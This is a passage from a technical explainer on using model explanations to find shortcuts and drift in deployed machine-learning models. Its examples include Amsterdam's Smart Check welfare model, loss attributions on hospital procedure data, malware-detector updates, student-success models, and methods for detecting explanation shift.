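Without a warning, participants who saw explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 instead of 4, so the explanations created some doubt. But no method led them to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Someone has to choose the concepts before these scores can be computed, so the method can only test for problems that someone already suspects. It also missed the blur when the researchers tested for it.

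These experiments may have made detection easier than it is in practice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises studies that show people only cases containing the fault, since real users have to find those cases themselves. If 1% of X-rays have a hospital tag and an engineer looks at explanations for 50 random images, there is a 60% chance that none has a tag. She would need to look at about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

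Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they explain any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to detect differences in particular image properties, such as sharpness and contrast. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software that summarises large X-ray collections and suggests images for people to check by hand. Such tools can detect differences that are hard to see in a map, but only the kinds their designers thought to include.

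### A readable model in Amsterdam

A model whose terms people can read avoids some of these problems. A reader can see the asthma curve without first finding a patient with asthma, and the curve accurately shows what the model does because it is part of the model. This advantage shrinks as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and in their paper they examined it through the top six terms for each of three patients. The approach is also hard to apply to X-rays, since a single pixel has no medical meaning.

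The city of Amsterdam tried a system called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications by how much they seemed to need investigation. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which, like the pneumonia model, adds up terms that people can inspect. It had 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data. It published the results in 2025 with the newspaper *Trouw* and *MIT Technology Review*, which ran the article *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

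Before using the model for real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts review the ones it flagged. The city counted the mistakes in each group and found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

Anyone reading the 15 terms would also have needed to know how common each input value was in each group, and whether the people flagged had in fact done anything wrong. Suppose one term adds the same amount to the score of everyone who has recently moved house. If 40% of foreign applicants and 20% of Dutch applicants have moved, this term raises the average score of foreign applicants more, but its curve does not show this.

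Comparing a model's errors across groups requires choosing which error rate to use. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the first rate because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

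Changing the weights of the training cases almost eliminated the gap by nationality in a new check. Cases of non-Western applicants who had needed investigation counted for less, and cases of those who had not needed it counted for more. The weights for Western applicants changed in the opposite direction. The City of Amsterdam then stated in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

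The outcomes of the live pilot, from June to August 2023, contradicted both claims. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and these were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project. The case shows that a readable model can reach a live pilot with serious faults. It doesn't show that a careful reader would have learned nothing from the model's curves, because Lighthouse Reports does not describe what staff concluded from them.

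At least one of these faults could have been foreseen without explanations or outcomes. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The model sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Suppose the scores were calibrated on training data in which half the cases were positive, the true rate among applicants was 7%, and the two groups differed only in their share of positive cases (pure label shift). A score of 0.56 would then correspond to odds of (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93), or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports also considers the threshold too low and thinks the city could easily have raised it, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

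## Tracing errors to particular inputs once outcomes are known

The outcomes of Amsterdam's live pilot showed that the city's model was failing, but not which of its 15 inputs were responsible, because an error rate is one number for the whole model. Anyone who has the outcomes can look for the inputs responsible by dividing the error among them or by fitting a new model and comparing it with the old one.

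### Dividing up the error

A loss attribution applies the Shapley method to the model's loss instead of its prediction. For a case whose outcome is known, it starts from the loss of the average prediction and measures how much each input raises or lowers that loss, averaged over all orders in which the inputs can be added. An input's share is negative if it reduced the error and positive if it added to it.

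For applicants with average debt and two missed payments, the loss can be measured as the squared difference between their predicted risk and their default rate, in percentage points. Without any inputs, the lending model predicts 10%. Revealing their debt doesn't change the prediction because the debt is average, so debt gets a share of 0. Revealing the missed payments raises the prediction to 15%.

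| | True risk 15% | True risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a prediction of 10% | 25 | 0 |
| Loss at a prediction of 15% | 0 | 25 |
| Share of missed payments in the loss | −25 | +25 |

In the right-hand column, missed payments no longer predict default. The ordinary attribution is still +5, but the loss attribution changes sign because it also depends on the outcomes.

A lender sees who defaults, not each applicant's true risk, but the average share is the same as if it were calculated from true risks. With default coded as 1, an applicant with two missed payments who defaults gets a share of 0.85² − 0.90² = −0.0875, and one who repays gets 0.15² − 0.10² = +0.0125. The average share is −0.0025 if 15% of these applicants default and +0.0025 if 10% do. These values match the −25 and +25 in the table, which uses different units.

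Loss attributions can reveal a change that is hard to see in the total error. Among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example of concept shift, the expected mean squared error rises from 0.0888 to 0.0913 when missed payments stop mattering. Chance typically moves this average by about 0.0076, so nobody would notice the rise. The average loss attributed to missed payments rises by the same 0.0025, from −0.00125 to +0.00125, but chance moves it by only about 0.0007. Most of the randomness in the total comes from who happens to default. This affects the loss with and without missed payments as an input almost equally, so it largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

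An input's share of the loss can mislead for a single case. After the change, applicants with a debt ratio of 50 and two missed payments have a true risk of 18%, but the model predicts 23%. It would predict 10% with no inputs, 18% with debt alone and 15% with missed payments alone, so the losses are 64, 0 and 9, compared with 25 for the full model. Adding missed payments first lowers the loss by 55, because it raises a prediction that is too low. Adding them after debt raises the loss by 25. Their share is the average of these two changes, −15, so they appear to reduce an error that they cause.

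If m and d are the points that missed payments and debt add to the prediction, the share assigned to missed payments after the change is m² − md. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, md averages to zero over all applicants, so the average share is positive, as it should be. If people with heavy debts also tend to miss payments, the average understates the harm and can be negative.

The size of a share also depends on how the software fills in unrevealed inputs. Lundberg and colleagues' method for tree models, which includes loss attributions, draws the missing values from 200 background cases and averages the results. If the 1,000 applicants are the background, averaging the losses this way changes the shares from −25 and +25 to −37.5 and +12.5. The software also assumes that the inputs are independent and approximates the effect of the loss function, so its shares are less exact than its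 attributions for predictions.

### Three faults in hospital records

With two inputs, a lender could learn as much by counting defaults in each group, but a model with thousands of inputs has too many groups to count. Lundberg and colleagues tried loss attribution on the model with 2,185 inputs that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. Its inputs, such as diagnosis codes, the operating room and words from doctors' notes, were all available before surgery, so a hospital could use the predictions to schedule operations. The study used past records of 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals from June 2012 to May 2016. The researchers trained the model on the first year of records and simulated hospital use on the next three.

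Lundberg and colleagues planted the first fault themselves. For the last third of the data, they recorded operating room 6 as room 13 and room 13 as room 6, a mistake a programmer might make when changing the codes. The total error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures, did not reveal the swap because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures. However, the share of the loss attributed to the room 6 input changed clearly from negative to positive. They point out that monitoring input statistics would not detect a swap between two equally busy rooms, since each label would appear as often as before.

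The researchers had not known about the second fault, a pipeline error that ordinary data cleaning had missed. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the loss share of the general anaesthesia input rose sharply for a while. They checked the hospital's system and found that a temporary configuration problem had broken the link between two parts of the record. Normally, completing a note about the start of anaesthesia filled in the type of anaesthesia automatically. While the link was broken, the field stayed blank for some procedures at one of the hospitals.

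The third problem was a gradual concept shift. One input recorded whether the patient was having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure in which doctors scar heart tissue to stop an irregular heartbeat. This input reduced the error at first, but it helped less over time and was increasing the error by the end. The hospital had started using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, which is faster than burning it point by point. The burning catheters had also improved, and specialised technologists had shortened the preparation. The model's predictions were still based on how long ablations took in its training year.

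In both unplanned cases, the attribution identified an input, and people at the hospital supplied the cause. Records from the ablation laboratory confirmed that the procedure's average duration had dropped during 2014. Without this information, someone looking at the plot could not have distinguished a change in medical practice from a gradually introduced coding error, which would need a different fix.

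The planted swap is the weakest evidence of the three, since the researchers knew which input to look at and when. The anaesthesia fault is more convincing because they discovered it from the plot. But a hospital can't estimate from three examples how many false alarms to expect. If it tested all 2,185 inputs for a change at the usual 5% level, about 109 would appear to have changed even if none had. The ablation trend would pass a much stricter test. Lundberg and colleagues compared the first 30,000 procedures of the simulated deployment with the last 60,000 and calculated a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, though they chose this comparison after seeing the trend.

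Surgery also suits the method unusually well because a hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, whereas a lender would have to wait a year or more for the outcomes needed to draw the same plot.

Loss attributions can also show why an input improves a model's predictions. In the hospital model, the time of day reduced the error most for procedures starting just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when the hospital scheduled its long elective operations. The model used the time of day to recognise these operations. This would stop working if the hospital changed its timetable, so the plot gives staff a reason to check the model before they change the timetable.

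### Comparing the old model with a new one

A loss attribution shows that an input has begun to increase the model's loss, but not how that input now relates to the outcome. To find out, the lender can fit a new model to recent outcomes and compare its explanations with the old model's for the same applicants. In the lending example, the share assigned to two missed payments would fall from +5 to about 0. If both explanations use the same reference data, the difference must come from the models themselves, which were fitted to different outcomes. The comparison can therefore reveal a concept shift that doesn't appear in the old model's explanations.

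The fitted functions can also differ for other reasons, including chance. With 1,000 new outcomes from people with average debt, the estimated effect of a missed payment would typically fall within 1.3 points of its true value of zero. With only 100, it would typically fall within 4.2 points, so the lender could easily conclude that the effect is still 5 points.

Another reason is underspecification. In the lender's records from two towns, the form and the town always went together, so refitting could move all 15 points from one to the other even though nothing had changed in either town. The lender can check for this by refitting the model several times on the old data and measuring how much the explanations vary. Only differences larger than that variation would suggest a change in the world.

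In *Understanding Update of Machine-Learning-Based Malware Detection by Clustering Changes in Feature Attributions*, Fan, Shibahara and colleagues apply the comparison to programs that detect malicious Android apps. These detectors become outdated as new malware appears, so their owners retrain them regularly. The researchers wanted to know whether an update had improved the detector and, if not, why.

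They collected 72,884 apps from 2016 to 2018 and counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. (Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so here too the outcomes come late.) They then simulated three updates. In each, they removed the older half of the training data and added apps from the next six months. Some updates used a random sample of the new apps, while others used a deliberately biased one. These are the results for the second update:

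| New apps in the training data | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on later apps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.952 | 0.927 |
| Latest month only | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| Malware from three large families only | 0.969 | 0.898 |
| Easily detected malware only | 0.973 | 0.873 |

The old detector had an AUC of 0.893 on the same later apps. The update that scored highest in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, did the worst of the updates on later apps, worse even than the old detector. The held-out apps had the same bias as the rest of the training data, so learning that bias raised a model's score.

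To see what had changed, Fan and colleagues calculated each input's Shapley value for an app under the old model (v₁) and the new one (v₂), and then a rate of change:

rate = (v₂ − v₁ ± 0.01) / (min(|v₁|, |v₂|) + 0.01)

The first 0.01 is added for an increase and subtracted for a decrease. An input that goes from 0 to 0.10 gets a rate of 11, while one that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 gets a rate of 1. The measure therefore picks out inputs that the model has started or stopped using. The method then groups apps whose most changed inputs largely overlap. For each group whose average prediction changed, it lists up to ten inputs.

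After one update with a random sample, the inputs in one group mostly concerned near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payment, and those in another concerned video playback. An engineer using a list ordered by ordinary Shapley values would have had to read as far as the 109th input to find them all. After the second update, which used only three malware families, the method found a group of malicious apps that the old detector had caught and the new one missed. The biased sample had made the detector stop using inputs that had helped to identify these apps, such as components with "qihoo" or "blue.sky.vn" in their names, which now had a value of 0.

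The method's warnings were not always right. Fan and colleagues treat a small number of groups as a sign that the model has learned only a few malware families. They therefore flagged the second update with a random sample because it produced only one group, although the model's AUC on later apps had risen from 0.893 to 0.927. They also acknowledge that they still need a user study, so we don't know whether engineers would draw the right conclusions from the lists. Engineers apply the method after updating a model, so they can detect that the old model is outdated only indirectly, from what the new one has learned.

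### Asking a model when a case occurred

In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) train a second model to predict when a case was observed, and then explain that model. If it does no better than guessing from the overall proportions of old and new cases, nothing has changed. Otherwise, the cases it confidently places in one period are the ones affected by the change.

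Whether this reveals a concept shift depends on what the second model sees. Suppose the lender mixes the 1,000 applicants from before missed payments stopped mattering with 1,000 from afterwards. A model that sees only debts and missed payments gives everyone a 50% chance of being new, because the mix of applicants hasn't changed. A model that also sees who defaulted can do better:

| Missed payments | Outcome | Old cases | New cases | Chance of being new |
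|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default | 12.5 | 25 | 67% |
| 0 | Repaid | 237.5 | 225 | 49% |
| 2 | Default | 37.5 | 25 | 40% |
| 2 | Repaid | 212.5 | 225 | 51% |

A default by someone with a clean record is the clearest sign that a case comes from the new period. An analyst can then apply any explanation method to this second model. An importance ranking would include both missed payments and the outcome, because the relationship between them has changed. A counterfactual explanation would describe the smallest change that makes an old case look like a new one. Hinder and colleagues consider such explanations especially useful for data such as images, where single inputs have no meaning.

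The simplest version compares two periods, so the analyst must first know when the change happened. Hinder and colleagues therefore also describe a version for gradual change, which divides the cases into groups that each follow their own pattern over time. Both versions describe how the data have changed, even if the change does not affect the lender's model. For example, the second model may easily detect a change in an input that the lending model does not use.

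### Dividing a fall in performance among its causes

Often several things change at once, and the lender wants to know how much each contributed to a fall in the model's performance. *Explaining Drift using Shapley Values* (2024) proposes DBShap, a framework that uses the Shapley method to measure these contributions. The possible causes are changes in individual inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

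The earlier model, which erred on 5% of salaried and 20% of self-employed applicants, can illustrate such a division between two causes. Suppose the salaried share falls from 90% to 50% and, at the same time, a change in the relation raises the error rate for the self-employed to 30%.

| | Old relation | New relation |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of applicants | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| New mix of applicants | 12.5% | 17.5% |

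The error rate has risen by 11 points. The new mix adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 8. The new relation adds 1 point if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 3. If the lender had tested the new relation only on the old mix, it would have attributed just 1 point to it.

The division helps the lender choose a remedy. Refitting the model on recent outcomes addresses the 3 points due to the new relation, while reducing the 8 points due to the new mix requires a model that predicts better for the self-employed. But only two of the four error rates actually occurred, so the lender has to estimate the other two by reweighting cases. For the old mix with the new relation, it also needs new outcomes. Both estimates require enough cases of each kind in both periods, which is harder to ensure as the number of inputs grows.

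### Student models in Siberia

If loss attribution finds the harmful inputs, an obvious fix is to remove them. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025) tried this at Siberian Federal University in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*. The university's Pythia service predicts which students will fail at least one course in the current semester, so that staff can help them in time.

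One of Pythia's models uses administrative records such as age, field of study and past grades. The researchers trained it on 115,635 records from 2018 to 2021, and its performance declined only slightly over the following years. Loss attributions showed little change, and retraining on the previous year's data kept the model stable. Its main weakness was first-year students in the autumn, for whom its score was 16% to 20% lower than for older students. These students had no university grades yet, so the model's most important inputs were blank. The researchers found this weakness by comparing groups of students, without using attributions.

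Two other models, one for autumn and one for spring, also use clicks and marks from the university's online courses. Both did almost perfectly in cross-validation on data from 2022. But the autumn model's recall, the share of failing students it caught, fell from 99% to 58% a year later, and the spring model's fell from 99% to 74%.

Kustitskaya and colleagues compared each input's loss attributions on the training data and the new data, week by week. Because a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant, they also required the difference to be large relative to the spread of the values. In week 14 of the spring semester, an input that averaged forecasts of the student's course results had a mean loss attribution of −0.05 in 2022 and +0.01 in 2023, so it had gone from reducing the model's loss to slightly increasing it. Most of the other inputs had also drifted, with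 25 of 33 in the spring model and 28 of 35 in the autumn model.

Kustitskaya and colleagues tried three repairs, retraining on the 2022 data each time. Choosing settings that made the models simpler brought no noticeable improvement, and neither did removing the inputs that had drifted most. Doing both left nine inputs in each model and improved recall somewhat, but the researchers concluded that the gain was not substantial. The repaired models were only a little better than the one that used no course data.

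Some of the apparent drift may come from comparing new data with the training data. Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that the models were overfitted, meaning that they had memorised details of the training data. An overfitted model makes very small errors on its training cases, so its inputs look more helpful there than on any new cases, even ones from the same semester. Loss attributions would then appear to drift even if the students and courses had not changed. Comparing the new data with held-out students from 2022 would separate the effect of overfitting from real change. The near-perfect cross-validation scores may have a similar cause. The data contain weekly records for each student, so if some of a student's weeks were used for training and others for testing, the model could do well by recognising the student.

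Removing an input can also be the wrong repair when the input has really changed. In the hospital model, ablations became shorter, but knowing whether a patient is having one still helps predict how long the operation will take. Refitting the model on recent procedures would correct the error without losing that information. Removal makes sense when an input no longer has any relation to the outcome, as with missed payments in the lending example, or when the relation changes too often to learn. Kustitskaya and colleagues suspect that it changes too often in the course data, because teachers design their online courses very differently. They think standardising the courses may help more than adjusting the models.

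Pythia's staff can calculate loss attributions only twice a year, after the exams. During the semester they can calculate ordinary attributions for each week's predictions, but Kustitskaya and colleagues have not found a clear relationship between shifts in the two kinds of attribution.

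## Monitoring explanations before outcomes are known

A lender can compare the feature attributions for new applicants with those for past ones before it knows who will default. If their distributions differ, something has changed in the cases the model scores, and the lender may want to find out what. Mougan and colleagues call this an explanation shift and built a detector for it. Whether a shift means more errors depends on why the explanations changed.

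### A detector for explanation shift

The detector turns the comparison into a prediction task:

1. Fit the model f to the training data.
2. Calculate the attributions for a held-out set of cases from the same distribution, one number per input, and label each set of attributions 0.
3. Calculate the attributions for the new cases, and label these 1.
4. Train a second classifier, g, on half of the labelled attributions to tell old from new.
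5. Measure the AUC of g on the other half.

An AUC near 0.5 means that g separates the two sets of explanations no better than chance, so the detector reports no change. Held-out cases serve as the reference because a model may have memorised its training cases. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression for g, so its coefficients show which inputs' attributions have changed.

If nothing has changed, the AUC should be close to 0.5, but how close depends on the number of cases. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new explanations in the test half, chance usually keeps it between about 0.475 and 0.525. With 100 of each, it can easily reach 0.57 by chance. With 50,000 of each, even 0.505 is more than chance would explain, so a very large lender will detect shifts too small to matter.

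Suppose the lender's new advertising attracts people with heavier debts. The average debt ratio rises from 30 to 35, with a standard deviation of 10 before and after, and missed payments stay the same. The lending model's attributions for debt now average +2 instead of 0, and g can reach an AUC of about 0.64. This is a clear explanation shift, but all the predicted risks are still right if people with a given debt ratio default as often as before.

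A model can lose accuracy even when the AUC is 0.5, because a concept shift can leave a fixed model's explanations unchanged. Mougan and colleagues offer their method as a source of hints about how the new data interact with the model, and acknowledge that it can't predict a loss of accuracy.

### Why explanations can change when predictions do not

A lender could monitor the predictions alone, which is simpler. Mougan and colleagues argue for explanations because any change in the predictions also changes the explanations, while the reverse is not true. The proof uses the fact that Shapley values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction:

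φ₁(x) + … + φ_M(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

As long as the reference data stay the same, a case's prediction equals the average prediction plus the sum of the case's attributions. So if two cases have different predictions, at least one attribution must differ too. Mougan and colleagues state this for single cases, but a monitor compares distributions. Because the attributions determine the prediction, two sets of cases with the same distribution of explanations must have the same distribution of predictions. If the distribution of predictions has shifted, the distribution of explanations must therefore have shifted too.

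To show that the reverse fails, they use a model that adds two independent inputs, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and swap the ranges of the inputs:

| | Reference data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | Uniform from 1 to 2 | Uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Prediction | Triangular from 1 to 3 | Triangular from 1 to 3 |
| Attribution of x₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

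The predictions have the same distribution in both periods, but the attributions don't overlap. (The paper gives the distribution of the predictions as uniform from 0 to 3, which is a mistake because the sum of these inputs can't be below 1 and is most often near 2. The argument depends only on the distribution staying the same.) Monitoring the predictions would miss this shift, while the detector would find it with an AUC of 1. The model may still be as accurate as before, because the outcome may still be the sum of the two inputs.

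Monitoring the inputs would also have revealed the shift, since both inputs moved. For any linear model, if the software fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, each attribution is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is just the input on another scale. Monitoring the attributions can therefore reveal nothing more about the new cases than monitoring the inputs that the model uses.

Attributions have the advantage of leaving out inputs the model doesn't use. Mougan and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on two of three inputs, then raised the third by one standard deviation. With 50,000 cases, a test of that input found a shift, while tests of the predictions and the attributions found none. A lender whose model uses only two of the 50 fields on its forms would avoid many pointless alarms this way. The advantage depends on the type of Shapley value, though. Software that fills in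 unknown inputs according to how they relate to the known ones can give credit to an unused input, as it did for the applicant's district in an earlier example. A shift in that input could then set off an alarm.

### The correlation experiment

Monitoring each input separately can miss a change in how inputs go together. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases with two unrelated inputs, both from a standard normal distribution. They drew another 50,000 in which each input had the same distribution as before but the two had a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was the product of the inputs plus some noise, and the model was a gradient boosting model fitted to the first set. They then tested for a difference between the two sets:

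| Quantity compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| First input | 0.33 |
| Second input | 0.60 |
| Attribution of the first input | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Attribution of the second input | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The contrast comes largely from the choice of model. Suppose the model has learned the product exactly. Someone who knows only x₁ expects a product of 0, because x₂ averages 0, and the same applies to someone who knows only x₂. The whole prediction therefore comes from knowing both, and each input is attributed half of it, x₁x₂/2. A correlation of 0.2 raises the average product from 0 to 0.2 and the average attribution from 0 to 0.1. The attributions change because the predictions do, and a table in the paper confirms that prediction-based detectors also catch this kind of shift.

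If a model adds the inputs instead of multiplying them, its attributions may not reveal a change in how the inputs are related. Each attribution is the input minus its average, and since neither input's distribution has changed, testing the attributions one by one finds no change. According to an appendix to the paper, the attributions of a linear model also change, but this is for Shapley values that account for how the inputs are related in the new data. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and a correlation of 0.2, the first attribution would be 1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, whose standard deviation is about 8% larger than that of x₁. This change appears only if the software recalculates the relation between inputs from the new cases. If it keeps the old reference data, in which the inputs are unrelated, both types of Shapley value give the same attributions as before.

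Testing each attribution separately can miss changes in the lending model's predictions. Suppose that half of the past applicants had a debt ratio of 40 and no missed payments, and the other half had a ratio of 20 and two missed payments. Their predicted risks were 9% and 11%, respectively. Among new applicants, half have a ratio of 40 and two missed payments, and half have a ratio of 20 and no missed payments, so the predictions are 19% and 1%. In both periods, the debt attribution is +4 for half of the applicants and −4 for the other half, and the missed-payment attribution is +5 for half and −5 for the other half. The distribution of each attribution is therefore the same in both periods, although every prediction is different. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proves the same point with an example about comparing social groups, and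 concludes that one has to test the attributions together.

Testing the attributions together requires a suitable classifier. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each attribution, and in this lending example every choice of weights gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier that can use interactions between attributions, such as gradient boosting, would separate the two groups perfectly. So although explanations provably change whenever predictions do, a given detector may miss the change.

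Attributions did have an advantage in a further experiment, where Mougan and colleagues added a third, independent input to the product. As the correlation between the first two inputs grew, the explanation detector responded more strongly than one based on predictions. The third input makes the predictions vary more but doesn't contribute to the change. Separate attributions isolate this variation, which makes the change in the other two inputs easier to detect. The coefficients of g were clearly different from zero for the first two inputs and close to zero for the third, so they also identified the right inputs.

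### Census records, a hospital and commercial products

Mougan and colleagues ran a test on real data from an American census survey. They trained a gradient boosting model on Californians' answers from 2014 to predict whether a person's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 answers from California and elsewhere. The explanations differed least for Californians and most for residents of Puerto Rico, mainly in the attributions for citizenship status. When the model predicted income instead, the explanations differed most for Kansas, and the changes included the attributions for place of birth, race and working hours.

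The same difference between two populations can therefore matter for one model and not for another, which monitoring inputs alone wouldn't show. But these results don't show whether the model's predictions were worse in Puerto Rico or Kansas, so someone deciding whether to use the Californian model there would still need local outcomes.

In a 2021 study in *Scientific Reports*, Christopher Duckworth and colleagues used explanations to describe data drift and detect new health risks in emergency department admissions during COVID-19. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, cite this study as a demonstration that one can track how strongly each input influences a model's predictions and treat changes as an additional sign of drift and emerging health risks.

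A change in a feature's importance can tell staff about their patients or warn them that the model is becoming unreliable. Suppose a model gives more weight to breathing difficulties than to most other symptoms. When a respiratory virus spreads, more patients arrive with that symptom, and its average importance rises. Staff learn something about their patients even if the model predicts admissions as well as before. To serve as a warning about the model, the change would also have to come before the predictions get worse. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) criticises earlier work on attribution monitoring, including the emergency department study, for not testing whether it does.

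According to Decker and colleagues, two commercial products, Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor and Google's Vertex AI Model Monitoring, already track feature attributions and treat changes in them as a sign that performance may have declined. Decker and colleagues object that nobody has established when such changes reliably indicate a decline, and that these changes don't explain why a model has got worse. They add that attribution methods can be sensitive to shifts in the data, so attributions calculated on shifted data may be unreliable.

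### Estimating the damage input by input

Decker and colleagues propose Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), a method that estimates the loss itself. It matches each new case to an old one whose outcome is known, and assumes that the new case will have the same outcome. It finds the matches with optimal transport, a technique that pairs up two sets of points so that the total of a chosen measure, usually the squared distance between paired inputs, is as small as possible.

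Suppose that a faulty update adds 30 points to every recorded debt ratio and two to every count of missed payments. Optimal transport then matches a new applicant who has a recorded ratio of 50 and two missed payments to a past applicant with a ratio of 20 and none. The past applicant repaid, so the method assumes that the new one will repay too. It then gives the model different combinations of the old and new values and calculates the squared error each time, here in squared percentage points:

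| Inputs with their new values | Predicted risk | Loss if she repays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1 |
| Debt ratio only | 13% | 169 |
| Missed payments only | 11% | 121 |
| Both | 23% | 529 |

The shift raised the estimated loss by 528. Changing the debt ratio adds 168 if it is changed first and 408 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 288. Changing missed payments adds 120 if they are changed first and 360 if they are changed second, so their Shapley value is 240. These values divide up an estimate that depends on borrowed outcomes, unlike the loss attributions a lender can calculate once outcomes are known.

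Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error. Suppose the shift transforms old cases into new ones as the matching assumes, and outcome probabilities differ by at most ε between each old case and its new version. Then, for any loss between −1 and 1, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one. The lender can't measure ε without new outcomes, so it has to judge from the likely cause of the shift whether ε is small.

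For the faulty update, ε is zero because wrong records don't change who repays. But suppose that each applicant's debt ratio is 20 points higher than a past applicant's because people really have borrowed more, and the model correctly predicts risks that are 8 points higher. XPE is calculated as if people default as rarely as their matches did, so it shows the model overestimating everyone's risk by 8 points. That result would be right if a software fault had added the 20 points. The new records look identical in both cases, so the lender has to know whether the increase in debt is real.

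XPE also misses the concept shift in which missed payments stop predicting default. Each new applicant matches a past one with the same debts and missed payments, so the outcomes borrowed from past applicants still reflect the old link between missed payments and default, and the estimated loss stays the same.

XPE does well when a fault doesn't change the outcomes. Decker and colleagues took four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and damaged them in eight ways, such as adding fog or spatter. For each method, they measured the correlation between the importance it gave to groups of pixels and the fall in loss when they restored those pixels. XPE's average correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. They also tested a simpler method that takes the difference between the ordinary attributions of the two matched images, which is related to monitoring attributions.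 Its correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.32. This is evidence against using changed attributions to locate the cause of a loss, although the commercial products compare many cases at once rather than matched pairs.

In another test, they trained a network to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices. As they raised the share of women in the new recordings, XPE assigned more importance to the frequencies that distinguish women's voices from men's, while the simpler methods' results hardly changed. An engineer who didn't know who was speaking could have learned from this that the training data were one-sided.

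The results were weak on tables of data, which are closer to what a lender has. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average, a milder version of the fault that set every debt ratio to 30. They then measured how closely the importance assigned to that column correlated with the actual change in loss from case to case. They ran eight tests, using four datasets with two models each. XPE's correlation was 0.12 or lower in seven tests and 0.43 in the other. It beat the comparison methods in most tests, but mainly because their correlations were close to zero or negative.

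### Whether the warning comes in time

A warning is little help if it comes after a model has failed, so Szandala and Raczkowski measured the time between a change in a model's explanations and the loss of its accuracy guarantee. Their models classify graphs, which are networks of points joined by links (edges), such as accounts linked by payments. The explanation weights each edge by its importance. The guarantee came from conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a target rate, here 90% of the time.

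Explanations should give an early warning of failure only if the model has other evidence to fall back on. Suppose a bank's model can recognise fraud from either of two patterns, A and B, and criminals gradually stop producing A. The predictions stay correct as long as B remains, but the explanations change as soon as A weakens, because importance moves from A to B. If the criminals later stop producing B as well, the model will fail, but the bank will already have had a warning.

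To test this, Szandala and Raczkowski generated graphs with two dense clusters that indicated the positive class. About a third of the positive graphs had only cluster B, which made learning both clusters useful for classification. They kept the models unchanged, altered the new graphs in seven ways, and ran each test 30 times. Cluster A weakened before cluster B in all but the last three rows. A negative number means the alarm came after the guarantee had failed.

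| Change in the new graphs | Median warning, in time steps |
|---|---|
| Nodes of A disappear | 13 |
| Edges within A become rarer | 9 |
| Nodes of A disappear while harmless edges appear elsewhere | 8 |
| Edges within A move to other nodes | −14 |
| A and B collapse together | −1 |
| Edges become more common throughout the graph | No alarm in 30 runs, although the guarantee failed in all 30 |
| Harmless edges appear elsewhere | No alarm in 30 runs |

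Before introducing any change, the researchers tested each model on graphs without cluster A. Of the 30 models, 18 still had an accuracy above 96%. For these, the median warning time was 29 steps when nodes disappeared and 20.5 when edges became rarer. For the other 12, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps too late. This is good evidence that the warning depends on the model having a fallback. To use this check, however, a bank would need labelled cases and would have to know in advance which pattern would disappear.

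Warning times were also longer when more time passed between the start of a change and the failure of the guarantee (rank correlation 0.79). Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because both periods end at the moment of failure. Even so, no monitor can warn far ahead of a sudden collapse.

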